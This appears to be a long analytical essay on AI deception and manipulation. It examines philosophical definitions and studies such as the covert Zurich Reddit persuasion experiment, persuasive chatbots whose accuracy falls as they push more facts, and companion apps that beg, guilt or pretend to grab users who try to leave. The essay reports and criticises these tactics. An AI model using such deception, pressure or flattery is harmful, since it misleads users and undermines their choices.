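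*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) makes a related criticism of a different definition. Park and colleagues define AI deception as systematically inducing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. This definition is useful for classifying risks, but it is too coarse to distinguish between two causes of a false statement. A model might repeat a misconception because its training made those words likely, or it might favour a false statement because of its expected misleading effect.

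None of this refutes Tarsney, who defined deceptive statements rather than deceivers, as Thormann acknowledges. The user ends up with the same false belief about the seahorse whatever caused the answer, but the cause matters to the developer. Better sources might correct the seahorse answer, whereas a model that misleads people because doing so is rewarded could do it again on a subject nobody has checked. An evaluator should therefore record whether a system's statements misled people and, separately, whether it produced them because they were misleading.

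### Kind deceptions

Whether a kind deception is wrong depends partly on why deception is wrong. Suppose the rehabilitation robot from the SHAPE paper shows a stroke patient higher scores than she earned so that she doesn't give up.

One explanation of why deception is wrong is that it breaches trust. The makers of the robot invited the patient to rely on its scores, and used her reliance to mislead her. If she had asked them at the start to hide bad weeks from her, doing so would not have breached her trust. This explains why a lie from someone's own assistant seems worse than the same lie in an advertisement. It explains less well why it is wrong to fool a suspicious stranger who never trusted the liar.

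Another explanation is that anyone who informs other people has a duty to take some care over what they end up believing. This explanation applies easily to language models, because someone can be careless without intending to deceive. A company that knows its chatbot invents court cases, and releases it to lawyers without a warning, has neglected that duty even though it would prefer the cases to be real. The robot's makers can reply that they did take care of the patient, since they wanted her to walk again. Her recovery might outweigh the false belief, but the duty concerns what she believes, so wanting her to recover doesn't fulfill it.

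Deception also prevents people from scrutinising what is happening to them. A patient who doesn't know that she has stopped improving can't ask whether the exercises are working or look for another therapist. The false scores may be useful while she exercises, but she will also rely on them when she decides whether to go back to work or move to a flat with stairs. This seems the strongest objection to the robot, because it applies even if the makers' motives are good and the exercises help her.

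By Tarsney's definitions, the robot's scores are deceptive because they move the patient away from what she would believe about her progress if she had all the information. But he counts a statement as manipulative only if it tends to move someone's choice further from the one they would endorse under semi-ideal conditions, so the scores aren't manipulative if the patient would endorse carrying on with the exercises under those conditions.

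Tarsney takes no position on paternalism in general, but he opposes it in AI for the foreseeable future. In one of his examples, a system conceals evidence about side effects so that people will believe, correctly, that vaccines are generally safe. In the other, a system exaggerates the short-term benefits of exercise. To tell such well-meant deception from malign deception, someone would have to make controversial judgements about what people should believe and what is good for them. Developers or regulators would then, in effect, be training AI to spread their own views.

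This argument is strong against a chatbot with millions of users who want different things. It is weaker against the robot, because the patient and her therapist share a clear goal. Even so, the therapist could first try an honest alternative, such as telling the patient that the robot will show her scores only once a month. If that keeps her going just as well, showing her false scores is unjustified.

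### The Reddit experiment

In April 2025, the moderators of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, told members that they had been experimented on. For several months, University of Zurich researchers had used multiple accounts to post AI-written comments there without saying so. They posted more than a thousand comments, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*.

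The researchers hid that the comments were for research, but they hardly hid the intent to persuade, since people go to the forum for persuasion. They also hid the means. Members didn't know that they were arguing with an AI, or that another language model had inferred their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their old posts to help personalise the replies. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* quotes the detail about these inferences from the researchers' draft. According to iAfrica, the instructions to the AI also claimed that the users had given informed consent and agreed to donate their data, which was false.

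The experiment also involved outright deception. According to the moderators' post, as described in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. A reader commenting on the article asked why it mattered who wrote the words if they had an effect. That is a fair question about a pure argument, because its logic is the same whoever wrote it. But someone who claims to have survived a sexual assault is offering their experience as evidence, and here that experience was invented.

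The draft reported that the AI's comments were three to six times more persuasive than human ones, judging by how often people marked their view as changed. It also reported that users never raised the possibility that an AI had written the comments. The persuasion result doesn't show whether the changes of opinion lasted, or how much of the AI's success came from good arguments and how much from invented credentials.

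The researchers defended the experiment by saying that disclosure would have made it unfeasible, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that forum users ask for arguments against their views. They apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments but thought the subject was important enough to justify doing so. Their draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), cites warnings that malicious actors could use AI to produce deceptive content on an unprecedented scale. The university's ethics committee had approved the study. After the moderators complained, the university gave the principal investigator a formal warning, but it described the risks as minimal and said that suppressing publication would be disproportionate.

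Few of the critics accepted this. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sara Gilbert, research director at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether members would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the forum could do its job if they didn't. 404 Media reported that Reddit issued "formal legal demands" against the researchers. They abandoned the study, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

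The researchers' best argument was that secrecy was necessary, but needing it for their design didn't entitle them to it. They could have used a downloaded copy of the forum, as OpenAI had already done to test its models' persuasiveness without experimenting on the forum's members. The Zurich team would have learned less this way, because a copy can't show how people react in a live discussion. But they could at least have asked the moderators first and told the AI not to invent a story about rape.

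### Making influence visible

The study by Smith and colleagues, released in October 2026, comes close to running the disclosure test on real people. They recruited 500 people in the United States to seek advice from a chatbot, and secretly told the chatbot to steer each person towards a harmful goal. For example, it might nudge someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. They randomly assigned each person to an ordinary chat window or DISARM, an interface that exposes manipulative tactics. After exclusions, they analysed the responses of 250 people with the ordinary window and 238 with DISARM.

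The DISARM group chatted normally until the third reply, when they saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. After that, the interface tagged each reply that used a manipulative tactic. Participants could click on a tagged reply to highlight the relevant words and read an explanation of the tactic and the hidden incentive it might serve.

Participants rated their belief in a relevant statement from 0 to 100 before and after the chat. Those with the ordinary window moved an average of 15.3 points towards the chatbot's goal, while those with DISARM moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. Much of the chatbot's influence therefore seems to have depended on concealment. The warnings also lowered trust in the chatbot's good intentions, which averaged 3.5 on a seven-point scale with DISARM and 5.0 without it.

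The warnings did not make most people actively resist the chatbot. About 40% of the messages that DISARM users sent showed no resistance, and fewer than 5% challenged the chatbot's motives. The warnings affected how ethical or reliable people thought the chatbot was more than whether they planned to follow its advice. They protected people's beliefs without making them less confident, since confidence in their final beliefs rose by about 11 points in both groups.

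The study doesn't show whether people were responding to the evidence of manipulation or just to the warning. Everyone talked to a manipulative chatbot, so it also can't show whether DISARM would have made people reject good advice from an honest one. The researchers tested all the features together in a single session. Participants had to send at least seven messages, but in ordinary life someone who saw such a warning might leave, which could be the safest response.

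Detection is the biggest practical obstacle. DISARM avoided it because the researchers made the chatbot plan its tactics before each reply and gave those plans to the interface. When two of the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone, they agreed only moderately with each other, and a language model hardly agreed with them. For now, people who can see a chatbot's instructions and plans are best placed to provide accurate warnings. If they find a hidden harmful goal there, they should remove it instead of warning users about its effects.

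## Check whether the influence works through the person's reasoning

A language-learning app's chatbot openly sells annual subscriptions. Near the end of a woman's free trial, it tells her that she has finished 40 lessons in a month, which is more lessons than nine out of ten users finish, that she obviously has a rare gift for languages, and that the half-price annual plan ends at midnight. The lesson count and the deadline are accurate, though the company runs a similar discount most months. The chatbot made up the gift, because she passed the lessons by repeating them until she got them right.

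A check for concealment would find little beyond the other discounts, since she knows who is selling what. If the message is still objectionable, it is probably because of how it affects her judgement. People often say that such a message "bypasses her reason", which is also one of the twelve reasons on the SHAPE list, but that phrase is harder to apply than it looks.

### What bypassing reason could mean

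Subliminal advertising is the clearest example of influence that bypasses a person's reasoning, though it probably doesn't work. In the popular picture, a message too brief to notice makes people buy a Coke without thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the power of such methods wildly exaggerated, but uses them to show that literally bypassing reason would mean producing behaviour with no input from deliberation.

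On this strict reading, hardly anything people ordinarily call manipulation would qualify. In *(Online) manipulation* (2021), the philosopher Michael Klenk retells Barnhill's example of a father who thinks New York is dangerous. He keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes there, until she feels so guilty that she cancels her trip. She may well have thought about it all weekend. The subscription message also leaves the woman free to think until midnight.

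A looser reading counts any influence that isn't rational, including the father's. Like the broad definition of manipulation considered earlier, it covers graphic smoking warnings, such as pictures of diseased lungs. It also covers a charity's photograph of a family on the roof of a flooded house, and ordinary moral appeals, such as asking a bully to imagine being on the receiving end. Few people would call all of these manipulative. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, adds that people accept much of what credible sources tell them without consciously working through it. For example, a patient may sensibly take a pharmacist's word about a dose.

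One way out is to treat emotions as part of reasoning when they fit the facts. Fear is a fitting response to lung cancer, for example, and sympathy to a flood. This seems right, but someone still has to work out which emotional appeals fit, and the idea of bypassing reason was supposed to settle that. Klenk imagines a health assistant that looks through a user's purchases and tells them, "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal". To judge this assistant, it is more useful to ask whether one takeaway deserves shame than to point out that shame is an emotion.

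Some philosophers look for damage to reasoning rather than for influence that bypasses it. Jason Hanna suggests that manipulation uses non-rational means that make the target's deliberation worse, and Moti Gorin suggests that it deliberately fails to track reasons. Massimo Renzo holds that it exploits people's ability to respond to reasons. These proposals fit the father in Barnhill's example better. They also need an account of which reasons count, because a person's reasons can be moral or prudential, and can depend on the facts or only on what the person believes. A chatbot that frightens a rich man into giving to famine relief may make him respond better to moral reasons but worse to prudential ones.

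### Tricks and mistakes

Robert Noggle offered a more definite standard in 1996. He thinks there are norms for beliefs, desires and emotions, and he defines manipulative action as "the attempt to get someone's beliefs, desires, or emotions to violate these norms". A belief violates its norm if it is false, and an emotion does if it doesn't suit the situation. Attention can violate a norm too, when someone dwells on something less relevant to their choice. On this account, the picture of the lungs is acceptable if it makes smokers about as afraid as they should be.

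The account works best for characters like Iago, who tricks Othello into false beliefs, groundless suspicions and irrational jealousy. Claudia Mills describes the same sort of trickery as knowingly offering bad reasons disguised as good ones. Barnhill's version adds that the target falls short in ways that usually go against her interests, or probably do in the circumstances. That addition might excuse a coach who makes a nervous singer overconfident just before an audition.

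These philosophers disagree about whose standards determine whether an influence is manipulative. A company might sincerely believe its vitamin pills prevent dementia and use a chatbot that frightens elderly customers into buying them. Noggle and Mills would use the influencer's own standards, so on their view the company isn't manipulating anyone. Hanna would use objective standards, by which the fear and the belief are both faulty. Barnhill thinks people use the word "manipulation" inconsistently on this point. An investigator who cares mainly about the customers should probably prefer the objective version, because the company's sincerity doesn't make the customers' fear more accurate.

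Peer pressure, emotional blackmail and nagging are among the hardest cases for all these versions. Nagging was already a problem for the hidden-influence view. A father whose son nags him into buying a phone may end up believing nothing false and feeling only reasonable irritation.

Noggle's later theory, the Mistake Account, is meant to cover the father as well. In *Manipulation* (2025), Noggle defines manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. The mistake can be adopting a faulty belief or emotion, or it can be akrasia, which means acting against your own better judgement. Noggle argues that manipulative pressure works through akrasia. The father, for example, still thinks the phone is a bad idea when he pays for it. The theory also covers a companion chatbot that begs its user to stay online every night, if she keeps giving in while believing she ought to be asleep.

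But people sometimes give in to pressure for good reasons. If a man's friend threatens to sulk for a week unless he comes to the opera, the man may correctly judge that the opera would be less unpleasant than the sulking. He makes no mistake by going, but many people would still call his friend manipulative. Shlomo Cohen, who distinguished manipulation from deception in the work discussed earlier, is among those who doubt that manipulative pressure always works through akrasia. The two philosophers comment on each other's theories in a debate in the *Journal of Practical Ethics*.

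Noggle's 1996 definition is also hard to apply to software, because it requires an attempt to lead someone astray. Such an attempt is easy to find behind a scammer's messages but harder to find in another of Klenk's cases, which he takes from the designer Harry Brignull. A website owner uses software that tries out several designs on visitors and automatically keeps whichever sells most. The winning design may well use misleading tricks, even though the owner wanted only sales and never looked at how the design achieved them.

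### Not caring about reasons

Klenk's own account starts from this carelessness. In the 2021 paper, he defines manipulative action by two conditions. A manipulator *M* manipulates a person *S* if and only if:

- *M* aims for *S* to do, think or feel something, by means of some method; and
- *M* disregards whether that method reveals to *S* any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

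The second condition concerns the method, not the goal. A car dealer who sincerely believes that a customer needs a new car can still manipulate him if she would have used her pitch whether or not it showed him why he needed one. Klenk first called this "careless" influence but now prefers "indifferent", because "careless" made people think of someone lazy, and manipulators often plan with great care (Klenk 2024, *Rethinking Manipulation*).

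The account works best for automated systems, because indifference doesn't require a mind. Klenk says that a method can have a function even if nobody intends its effects. The function of YouTube's "watch next" list is to keep people watching, and it suggests videos whether or not they give the viewer any reason to watch them. The investigator can therefore examine what the system optimises for without deciding whether it intends anything. The same goes for the website that keeps its best-selling design.

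Gorin describes a politician who uses rational arguments to win votes, but only because she has worked out that they are the most effective tactic. She doesn't care whether they are true. On Klenk's view, she is manipulating the voters even if her arguments are good.

Klenk's definition covers a lot of innocent behaviour. Parents may care about a toddler's reasons for wearing shoes in the snow, but they get the shoes on with a song because the toddler can't yet follow an argument about frostbite. Klenk accepts that this is manipulation and suspects that it is often permissible. His position is consistent, but it means that proving that a system is manipulative by his definition doesn't prove that anything is wrong with it.

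A more serious difficulty is that a language model may never select its words in order to reveal reasons. If so, every reply it writes could count as manipulative, including a correct explanation of long division. Klenk recognises this risk and says such a result would be unhelpful. Looking at what developers reward may reduce the problem. A tutor trained on whether pupils can solve new problems has some built-in concern with reasons, while a sales assistant trained only on purchases has none. Many assistants fall in between, because developers train them partly on which replies people prefer, and people can prefer a reply for bad reasons.

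Klenk suggests looking for indifference by comparing what the system wrote with what it would have written if its aim had been to reveal reasons to this particular user. For the language app, an evaluator might give the same model the same user's record and ask it to help her decide whether to subscribe. If the new reply mentions the monthly discounts but not a gift for languages, indifference is a plausible explanation for the difference. But a model may write a poor reply even when asked to help, which would make the comparison unreliable.

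### Manipulation without a definition

One response to these counterexamples is to join the accounts with "or". Kenton and colleagues did this in a paper on language agents, counting an influence as manipulation if it bypasses rationality, tricks people or pressures them. They chose a broad definition for safety and acknowledged that it might be too wide. Klenk objects that such a definition produces all the false alarms that its parts produce. The definition also gives developers little guidance on how to fix a problem, since a disclaimer might deal with hidden influence but do nothing about pressure.

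Felicia Ackerman drew a different conclusion in 1995. She argued that manipulation is connected with a list of features, including deceptiveness, pressure, shrewdness and playing on non-rational impulses, but that no single one is necessary and none is sufficient. Cohen defended a more elaborate version in a 2025 book. He thinks that to see an influence as manipulation is to see it as operating a person like a mechanism. How well that metaphor fits depends on several features:

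- an intention to influence the person in this mechanical way;
- getting into the person's head;
- exploiting psychological vulnerabilities;
- a lack of transparency;
- effects that the person doesn't want;
- a departure from what people would expect in the situation.

Each influence then lies on a scale from clear manipulation to clear non-manipulation, with no sharp boundary. This explains why reasonable people argue about borderline cases such as sales talk, and why people keep finding exceptions to the other definitions. The view is also hard to refute with a counterexample, because it makes no claim about what every case must have in common.

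Cohen's scale is hard to use for decisions, because a developer who learns that a reply is "somewhat manipulative" still doesn't know whether to remove it. The scale also includes kind behaviour, such as using charm to put an insecure guest at ease, so Cohen denies that manipulation is even typically bad. Many people use the word as a criticism and would say that he is describing something else. If he is right, that is another reason to follow Barnhill's advice and report a reply's features instead of labelling it "manipulative".

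### Judging one message

The table applies the accounts to each part of the subscription message and shows whether that part would count as manipulative.

| Account | True lesson count | Flattery about her gift | Midnight deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason, read strictly | No | No | No |
| Bypassing reason, read loosely | No | Yes | Yes, if it works by making her anxious |
| Trickery (Noggle, 1996) | No, unless someone meant it to mislead her | Yes, if someone meant her to overrate her talent | Yes, if someone meant her to feel more rushed than the offer warrants |
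| Mistake (Noggle, 2025) | No, unless it works by misleading her | Yes, if she buys because she overrates her talent | Yes, if she buys against her better judgement |
| Indifference (Klenk) | Yes, if the chatbot used it only because it sells | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition |
| Cluster (Ackerman, Cohen) | Hardly | To a large degree | To some degree |

On Barnhill's version of trickery, it also matters whether the plan is bad for her. If she would use it every day for a year, her inflated confidence may not harm her.

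Most of the conditions in the table concern things the chat log doesn't record. Klenk points out that the sentence "you promised to give it to me!" could belong to a guilt trip or to an innocent conversation, and no classifier could distinguish the two from the words alone. To apply the trickery account, an investigator would need to find out what the company's staff intended. To apply the mistake account, the investigator would need to ask the woman why she bought the plan and whether she thought it was wise at the time. For the indifference account, the main evidence is what the developers rewarded in training and what they told the chatbot to do.

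Often the company doesn't need to settle which account is right. Every account except the strictest offers some grounds for objecting to the flattery, and the company can fix it by praising her persistence, which is real. It can fix the deadline by mentioning that similar discounts come round most months. The accounts disagree about the true lesson count, because Klenk's is the only one on which an accurate and relevant fact can be manipulative just because of why the system used it. That disagreement hardly matters for one lesson count, but it becomes important when a system changes minds mainly by supplying facts.

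### Persuasion by many facts

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) studied systems of this sort in three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, who talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers told each model which side to argue for. As in the 2026 study of debaters and canvassers, they measured effects on a 100-point scale of agreement, against a control group. People could stop after two turns and still be paid, but the conversations lasted an average of seven turns and nine minutes.

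The average conversation moved people by 9.4 points. Conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the GPT-4o effect remained.

The researchers also randomly varied the models' instructions. They told the model either simply to be as persuasive as possible or to use a particular strategy, such as telling stories, reframing the issue in moral terms or concentrating on facts and evidence. The instruction to use facts worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the simple instruction. Moral reframing did worse than the simple instruction, as did "deep canvassing", a sympathetic style of conversation that campaigners use on doorsteps. Tailoring the argument to the individual added only about 0.4 points on average.

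Conversations with more checkable claims were generally more persuasive, by about 0.3 points for each additional claim. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between experimental conditions. But nobody assigned the number of claims at random, so, as in the 2026 study, the length of the replies may have caused some of the extra persuasion.

A language model with web search rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. But accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and only 62% of them were accurate. Under other instructions, it made fewer than ten, and 78% were accurate.

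The next table shows the results of other changes to a model. "Post-training" is the training a model receives after it has learned to predict text. The reward model was a second AI that predicted how far each of at least 12 possible replies would change the person's mind, so that the system could send the most persuasive one.

| Change | Effect on persuasion, in points | Effect on the share of accurate claims, in percentage points |
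|---|---|---|
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o, compared with an older version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Adding a reward model to two open-source models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training the same open-source models to imitate persuasive conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| Telling an open-source model to use invented information as well as facts | −0.7 (not significant) | −2.5 |

With a reward model, a small open-source system became at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that a system combining all the most persuasive settings would move people by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points if they disagreed at the start. It would make about 22 claims per conversation, about 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition.

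The evidence doesn't support the conclusion that the models persuaded people by lying to them. The researchers found no sign that false claims made a conversation more persuasive once they accounted for the total number of claims. Telling a model to invent information didn't make it more persuasive either, though this is a fairly weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The researchers conclude that inaccuracy is more likely a byproduct of persuasion than a cause. The simplest explanation is that a model producing a great many facts starts to run out of accurate ones.

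### Rational persuasion or crowding out

Some of this is arguably rational persuasion. The models were more persuasive when they used evidence than when they used stories or moral reframing, and people deciding about pensions or immigration ought to respond to evidence. The patient at the pharmacy shows that people can take facts on trust without reasoning badly. If the facts are true and relevant and the listener has time to consider them, the strict bypassing, trickery and mistake accounts give no reason to object.

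But 25 claims in a nine-minute conversation is nearly three a minute, and few people could check them at that rate or think of what the other side would say about each. The researchers also told the models which side to take, so the models had no reason to mention the best evidence against it. Noggle's norm for attention applies here, because someone who hears 25 true facts about the cost of a new railway, and none about its benefits, may believe nothing false and still give the cost too much weight. The facts engage her reasoning but crowd out other facts she needs to reason well.

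The accuracy results make this worry more serious. The most persuasive settings also tended to produce more false claims, so listeners evidently didn't catch enough of the errors to cancel out the gain in persuasiveness. Their trust was reasonable in general, but it gave them little protection against this source. Someone arguing with a friend can at least assume that the friend has only a few facts to hand and will be embarrassed if they are wrong.

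Klenk's account would go further and count the system with the reward model as manipulative even if all its facts were true. That system is close to a software version of Gorin's politician. It picks the reply it predicts will change the person's mind the most, and its replies are mostly facts because facts work. If flattery worked better, it would presumably use flattery. A voter who received accurate and balanced information from it would have little to complain about on her own behalf, but its operator couldn't be sure that the next voter would receive the same. This indifference to the method of persuasion is a good reason to inspect such a system closely even when its replies look respectable.

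The study was not designed to separate rational persuasion from crowding out, because it measured people's opinions and not what they had been led to overlook. A follow-up experiment could do so by adding something like Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions. After the conversation, researchers would show participants the most important facts the model had left out, correct its errors, and give them time to think before asking for their opinion again. A comparison group would see the same material without the conversation, since the new facts would move some people anyway. If the two groups ended up with similar views, most of the original effect probably depended on what the model had left out or got wrong. If the first group stayed several points closer to the model's side, the model's arguments may have survived scrutiny, or people may simply have been swayed by hearing them first. Researchers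 could test for an order effect by showing some participants the added material before the conversation.

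## Check for pressure, lost options and missing consent

People can reason well and still have a complaint about an influence, because it may have changed the options they were reasoning about, which it can do without misleading them. A self-driving car that won't take the coast road removes an option from its passenger. If a gym app lets people join with one tap but makes them phone to cancel, they can still leave, but doing so is slower and more irritating.

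Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues point out that software can remove an option by refusing a request or by having no button for it. Attaching a severe enough burden to an option has the same effect. Smaller burdens and offers are harder to judge because both are common in ordinary life.

### Threats, offers and salaries

Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer depends on what it is compared with. The philosopher Robert Nozick, whose 1969 article still shapes the debate, called this the baseline. Here it means how well off someone would have been without the proposal, not what they would have believed or wanted. Kiener describes Nozick's two versions, a statistical baseline of what would normally happen and a moral baseline of what ought to happen. A robber's demand is a threat under both, because people who keep their wallets normally stay alive and have a right to stay alive.

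The baselines lead to different conclusions in Nozick's example of a slave owner who beats a slave every morning. One day the owner proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with a normal morning, but a threat compared with what the slave has a right to, which is a life without beatings or an owner. Nozick uses whichever baseline the recipient prefers, so he calls the proposal a threat.

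A subscription can have the same structure. A companion app might delete free users' conversations each month but keep them for anyone who pays. Compared with the app's usual practice, keeping conversations for a fee is an offer. But if the company advertised a companion that never forgets, users may have a right to those conversations, in which case the proposal is a threat to delete them. An investigator therefore needs to know what the company promised as well as what it usually does.

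An ordinary salary is an offer on both baselines, because someone who turns down a job wouldn't normally get that employer's money and isn't owed it. According to *Coercive Wage Offers*, most twentieth-century theorists concluded that such offers can't coerce anyone. But Zimmerman argues that a badly paid job offer coerces someone if the employer is also preventing them from looking for work elsewhere. In Joel Feinberg's example, a millionaire will pay for a child's life-saving treatment only if the mother sleeps with him. Feinberg thinks this coerces her, even though the millionaire did nothing to cause her situation, because she can't accept the consequences of refusing.

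Zimmerman's condition is easier to apply to a platform. A company that stops users from moving their data to a rival, then offers them a discount to stay, has helped create the lack of alternatives that makes its offer attractive. Feinberg's view covers more cases, but it might imply that a cheap therapy chatbot coerces patients who can't afford a human therapist. It seems more accurate to say that these patients have few options, and that the company does wrong if it exploits that.

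An offer can also be wrong without coercing anyone. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues mention one view that an incentive is unethical only if it gets someone to act for "the wrong sort of reason". For example, money is a normal reason to take a job but a bad reason to change one's vote.

Most chatbots have little power to coerce, since users can usually close the chat. The risk is greater when software controls something people can't do without, such as a benefits claim.

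### Pressure short of coercion

The displeased doctor in Faden, Beauchamp and King's book exerts a weaker kind of influence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they call it manipulation because the patient would find refusing awkward but not overwhelmingly difficult, which places the influence between persuasion and coercion. Feinberg similarly placed ways of getting people to act on a "spectrum of force" from compulsion to simple requests, with manipulation between coercion and persuasion.

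This account handles nagging and guilt trips well, which theories of hidden influence and trickery struggle to explain. But it leaves out trickery. Iago, for example, tricks Othello into distrusting Desdemona without attaching any penalty to trusting her. Most defenders of the account could accept this, because they claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation. But an investigator who looked only for pressure would miss cases like Iago's.

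The account also seems to include too much. A library fine pressures borrowers to return their books, but hardly anyone would call it manipulative. Joel Rudinow addressed this in 1978 by counting pressure as manipulative only if it plays on a supposed weakness that will leave the target unable to resist. The fine doesn't do this, but a companion chatbot might if it told a lonely widower how much it would suffer without him. "Unable" is probably too strict, since people who give in to guilt trips could often have refused. Still, Rudinow's condition explains why the widower has a stronger complaint than the borrower, even if the borrower loses more.

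### Saying goodbye to a companion app

Companion apps offer an ongoing friendship or romance with a chatbot, and many earn more when users stay longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what happens when users try to leave. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots at all. Across three datasets, 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations included a farewell, and longer conversations were more likely to include one.

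To see how the apps respond, the researchers had GPT-4o play the user and exchange four pairs of messages with a companion. The researchers then sent a goodbye from a prepared list, such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each of six apps, using new accounts or fresh conversations so that earlier chats wouldn't affect the results. Two people then sorted the replies by tactic. No human user sent the goodbyes, although the paper's abstract calls them "real farewells".

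The replies were manipulative in 59% of conversations on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37.4% for the five apps. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellness and belongs to a public benefit corporation, produced none, so companion apps can evidently do without these tactics. The study doesn't show that the other companies designed the tactics. On three of the apps, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, and on at least one of those apps, users create the characters.

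The researchers then tested the tactics on people. In one experiment, 1,161 US adults chatted for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion built on GPT-4. Everyone said goodbye and received, at random, either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps. They could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange like this and rated, among other things, whether they would consider giving up the app. The table combines the results. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from a neutral farewell.

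| Reply to the goodbye | Share of the manipulative replies found in apps | Further messages sent | Further seconds spent | Intention to quit, 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Suggests the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 0.98* | 43* | 48 |
| Claims to need the user and begs them to stay | 21% | 0.93* | 42* | 70* |
| Demands an answer | 20% | 1.46* | 55* | 60* |
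| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 16% | 3.60* | 98* | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 13% | 1.59* | 63* | 74* |
| Ignores the goodbye | 3% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

All five tactics kept people talking longer. The paper's headline claim that they raise engagement "by up to 14×" makes the effect sound bigger than it is, because people who got the neutral farewell wrote almost nothing. The most effective tactic, hinting at one more thing to say, kept people for an average of 82 extra seconds. In another experiment, with 1,160 people, it worked about as well after a five-minute chat as after a 15-minute one.

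The comparison may also overstate how much of the effect came from manipulation, because a plea or a question calls for an answer, while "Goodbye and take care" closes the conversation. Adding a friendly question about the user's evening as another comparison would have shown how many people reply even without manipulation. In 250 of the conversations that continued, the researchers found that 75.4% of people repeated that they were leaving, and 42.8% replied politely. Some even reassured Jessie. They knew they were talking to an AI, but they still followed the etiquette of saying goodbye to a person.

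The researchers also asked people how they felt when they read the reply. Curiosity helped explain the effect of the hint, and anger was linked to extra messages after all five tactics. Enjoyment and guilt explained none of the effects. But people answered these questions after the chat, so some who stayed may have concluded that they must have been curious.

### Pressure, bait and pretend force

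The clearest case of pressure is a reply that begs the user to stay, because it makes leaving harder by implying that it will distress the companion. If the chatbot can't feel distress, that implication is false and the reply is also deceptive. Demanding an answer is pressure too, since it makes leaving seem rude. Suggesting that the user is leaving too soon, as party hosts often do with guests, is a milder form.

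Hinting at one more thing to say is different because it offers the user a reward for staying, like a salary. If the companion has something worthwhile to tell the user, the offer may be harmless. If the hint is only bait, the objection is that it deceives people rather than that it pressures them.

When an AI pretends to grab the user's arm, it describes physical coercion but removes no option, because the user can still close the app. The same is true when it ignores a goodbye on a phone. On a voice-only device that ended conversations only when the software recognised a goodbye, ignoring one could trap the user for a while.

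Users' complaints are a poor guide to which tactics work. The pretend force made people want to quit. The hint kept them in the conversation longest, and though they rated it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell, it left them no more inclined to quit than the neutral farewell did. A company that removed only the replies its customers objected to might therefore keep the most effective one.

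The experiments tested people who had known Jessie for only 15 minutes, so they may understate the force of guilt. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, most of whom also shared parts of their chats. One woman had to swear each morning that she loved her companion, and it still wouldn't believe her. Another said her companion's farewell made her doubt her decision to delete the app. When a third woman wanted to break up, her companion threatened to kill itself. She ended the relationship, but the threat frightened her even though she knew it didn't come from a real person.

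Chen and Hiniker recruited people online, partly by contacting those who had posted about their companions, so the study can't show how common such episodes are. But it does show that pressure can be serious even when the threatened consequence is fictional. The woman's fear was real, and a developer could have foreseen it.

### Nudges, defaults and cancelling

Defenders of nudges reply to complaints like these that some steering is unavoidable. That can't excuse every deliberate choice, because the man who shoves his rival out of a crowded subway car still wrongs him by making him late for an interview. But the case doesn't show that deliberate steering is always wrong. A guard who used the same crush to ease a child away from the closing doors would have done nothing wrong.

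The dispute is therefore about which nudges resemble the shove. Many philosophers have tried to settle this by examining the psychological mechanism a nudge uses, but they haven't agreed on which mechanisms are manipulative. The burden a nudge places on people also matters. Kiener describes an experiment in which researchers put mirrors inside shopping carts to make people more conscious of their weight as they bought food. Caloia argues that the shame this causes some shoppers could make it coercive. "Coercive" seems too strong for a mirror, but he is right that a nudge can place a real burden on people without changing any prices.

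Some defaults are unavoidable, like the order of food in a cafeteria. When a free trial ends and the user does nothing, the subscription must either lapse or continue. But the company doesn't have to choose a rule that charges people who forgot. It could ask each user near the end of the trial whether to continue, or let the subscription lapse for anyone who hasn't opened the app in weeks.

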